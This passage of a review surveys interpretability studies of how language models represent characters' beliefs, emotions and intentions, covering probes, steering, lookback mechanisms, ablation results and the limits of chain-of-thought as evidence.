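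Linear probes could detect whether the statement was true from many attention heads. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. This is fairly good evidence that the model had combined which milk the statement mentions with what Noor saw. She believes "almond milk" if she saw the swap and "oat milk" if she didn't, so whether she believes the statement depends on both facts together, and a linear probe can't compute that combination from the two facts separately.

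Being able to read a belief from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it to answer. When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral along the direction that the probe had found for Noor's belief, accuracy on false-belief stories fell from 33% to 30%. Steering along a different direction, which marks false statements that the character believes, raised accuracy.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
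|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering along random directions had almost no effect. After steering, Mistral got both versions of a story right much more often, so it had become better at distinguishing them. DeepSeek's gain on false beliefs was almost as large as Mistral's, but DeepSeek got both versions right no more often than before.

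Using the direction found with belief questions also raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do, from 30% to 40%. The model therefore seems to use some of the same information for both kinds of question, but it was still wrong 60% of the time, so it has other problems too. The stories come from BigToM, a dataset that varies the everyday setting but always uses the same basic plot, in which something changes and the character does or doesn't notice. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also detect a character's beliefs in LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that processes video.

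### How a model looks up what Bob believes

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a language model's whole computation from story to answer, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In their example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains.

1. The model gives each character, container and drink a label for its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
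2. At the word "beer", the model stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle beside the label for the beer. It does the same for Carla, the cup and the coffee at the word "coffee".
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model brings copies of their labels to the last token. These match the labels stored at "beer", and the model retrieves the drink's label, "first".
4. The model uses "first" to look back again, and this time retrieves the word "beer".

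The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. The matching relies on the ordinary attention formula, in which the last token attends to an earlier token in proportion to

exp(q · k / √d).

Here q comes from the labels at the last token, k from the labels stored at the earlier token, and d is the number of entries in each vector. If the labels match, q · k is large and the model attends strongly to the earlier token.

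A patching experiment provides the best evidence for step 4. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the answer is "coffee". In a second story, Carla and her cup come first, and the cup contains tea. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second story into the original. If those activations already contained the answer as a word, the model should answer "tea". If they contained only the label "first", it should answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer in both. The model consistently answered "beer" when the activations came from layers 34 to 52, and it answered "tea" when they came from after layer 56. A mere association between Carla and a drink would not explain the answer "beer".

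If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model also looks back to the added sentence and treats Bob as knowing what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what information it retrieves from that sentence.

The procedure is systematic and works for any of the 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents in the dataset. It is less clear how much theory of mind it involves. In the example, asking what Bob believes the bottle contains is much the same as asking what he put in it. Nobody in the story is mistaken, and the prompt includes the rule that characters know only about actions they perform or observe. The dataset has just four story templates, all about the contents of containers.

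Tests on BigToM, which does include false beliefs, gave preliminary signs of the same steps at similar layers, but Llama stored the information in different parts of its activations. The procedure was systematic but broke down when the story got slightly longer. With a third character, object and drink added, none of the three models studied could consistently use the statements about who saw whom.

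### Outdated beliefs, photographs and Python lists

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) asked whether a model uses the same parts for false beliefs as for outdated records. In one of their stories, Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and then Bob drives it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The third task is a few lines of Python that change a list called `a`. If `b` was created with `b = a.copy()`, it keeps the old values, but if it was created with `b = a`, it changes too.

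In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, detected whether the belief, photograph or copy had become outdated. Another group, in layers 36 to 46, retrieved the answer. The researchers then steered 22 of the heads that detect outdated beliefs, using directions calculated from each task. The table shows how far each direction moved the answers, as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction.

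| Steered task | Direction from beliefs | From photographs | From Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

These heads also work on Python lists, which have no characters, so they can't depend only on a remembered version of the Sally and Ann story. That counts against the simplest form of the shortcut view. But the model's method doesn't seem to depend on understanding minds either, since the same heads handle questions about a photograph. People may differ, because one region of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs.

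The study used three story templates, about a food truck, a person's hair colour and a library book, but only one Python template. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still be using a very abstract template, and they didn't test intentions or desires.

Their method could help explain the failures on altered stories. If a model wrongly predicts that someone will be fooled by the label on a see-through bag, researchers could check whether these heads register an outdated belief. If they do, the model has failed to account for what the person can see, and if they don't, the error comes later, when the model retrieves the answer.

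### Damaging a few parameters

A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the ones on which theory-of-mind scores most depend. They estimated each parameter's importance as

F = (1/n) Σ gᵢ²,

where gᵢ measures how much a tiny change in the parameter would alter the model's error on story i. They took the parameters that mattered most for false-belief stories, left out those that also mattered most for ordinary text, and replaced the rest with an average value. These made up only about 0.001% of the parameters they examined, but Llama 3 8B's average score on false-belief stories and their controls fell from 61.7% to 49.0%. Random changes had no such effect.

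Altering these few parameters also made the models worse at copying text, and made most of them worse at answering academic questions, so the results do not show that theory of mind resides there. The researchers traced the damage to the way the models track word positions, which is necessary for understanding any story. They also tried many settings for each model and reported the most damaging one, which exaggerates the typical effect. Even so, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B Instruct hardly changed, and that of Jamba, which encodes positions differently, rose slightly.

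The damage raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy from 87.5% to 96% on stories where a misleading label fooled the character, but lowered it from 89.5% to 66.5% on stories where the character had been told the truth. It made the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken, as extra reasoning effort did with o3-mini.

### Feelings and intentions

Most of this work concerns beliefs, whereas Social IQa asks mainly about wants, feelings and motives. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, come closest to its questions about reactions. They used 6,800 short accounts of emotional events that follow no template. The writers of these accounts had said which of 13 emotions they felt and had rated the situation, for instance on how pleasant it was and who was responsible.

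In all ten models Tak and colleagues tested, probes could predict the emotion about as well from the middle layers as from later ones. Patching activations from one account into another often transferred the emotion, and for individual components this worked best in the middle layers. They then steered Llama 3.2 1B along directions for the writers' ratings. The model answered "anger" more often when they made another person seem more responsible, and "guilt" more often when they made that person seem less responsible. People's emotions follow the same pattern, so the model's answer apparently depends on something like a judgment of who is to blame.

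That is more than a pairing of "compliment" with "flattered", though the direction for blame might itself reflect words that often occur in accounts of angry people. The researchers steered only this one small model, and they analysed only accounts for which a model had already named the writer's emotion correctly, so the results don't explain its errors.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of mental states in 20 models. They identified units that responded differently to stories about beliefs, desires or intentions than to control stories, then set these units to zero, up to 1% of a model's total. Accuracy fell on theory-of-mind questions and on questions about implied meaning, such as irony. Zeroing the units that distinguished least between the two kinds of story lowered accuracy almost as much.

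Removing units found with stories about false beliefs and economic games had the clearest effects. Removing units found with stories about moral or communicative intent did no more damage than removing control units, so the evidence is weakest for intentions. The removals that did more damage also made the models worse at tracking objects through a text. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that social reasoning may rely partly on this ability, which fits the results for photographs and word positions.

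No published study appears to have traced how a model answers Social IQa items. One obstacle is that patching works best with pairs of texts that differ in a single respect. The two questions about Alex's spill would make such a pair, since they can share a story and a set of options. Researchers could record activations while the model answers what Alex needed to do before the spill, then patch them in while it answers what Alex will want to do next. If some part of the model represents which question it is answering, patching that part should change the answer from "mop up" to "have slippery hands".

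### What written reasoning can prove

A chain of thought is something the model has learned to write, even though it looks like a direct record of how the model answers. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, so a model can learn to write reasoning that doesn't explain how it reached that answer, as the models trained on ExploreToM probably did.

Written reasoning can still show that a model is able to produce a sound argument, and it can help locate an error, as when GPT-4o's reasoning didn't address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. But it doesn't show whether the model relied on that argument or considered anything it didn't write down.

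Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. If a model writes that Sophie never saw the onion move, they can change the sentence to say that she did and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the sentence affected it. If the answer stays the same, the model may have settled on it before writing the sentence, or it may have gone back to the story and noticed the mistake. Telling these two explanations apart would again require looking at the activations, but the lookback and photograph studies examined models that answered in a word or two, without writing any reasoning first.
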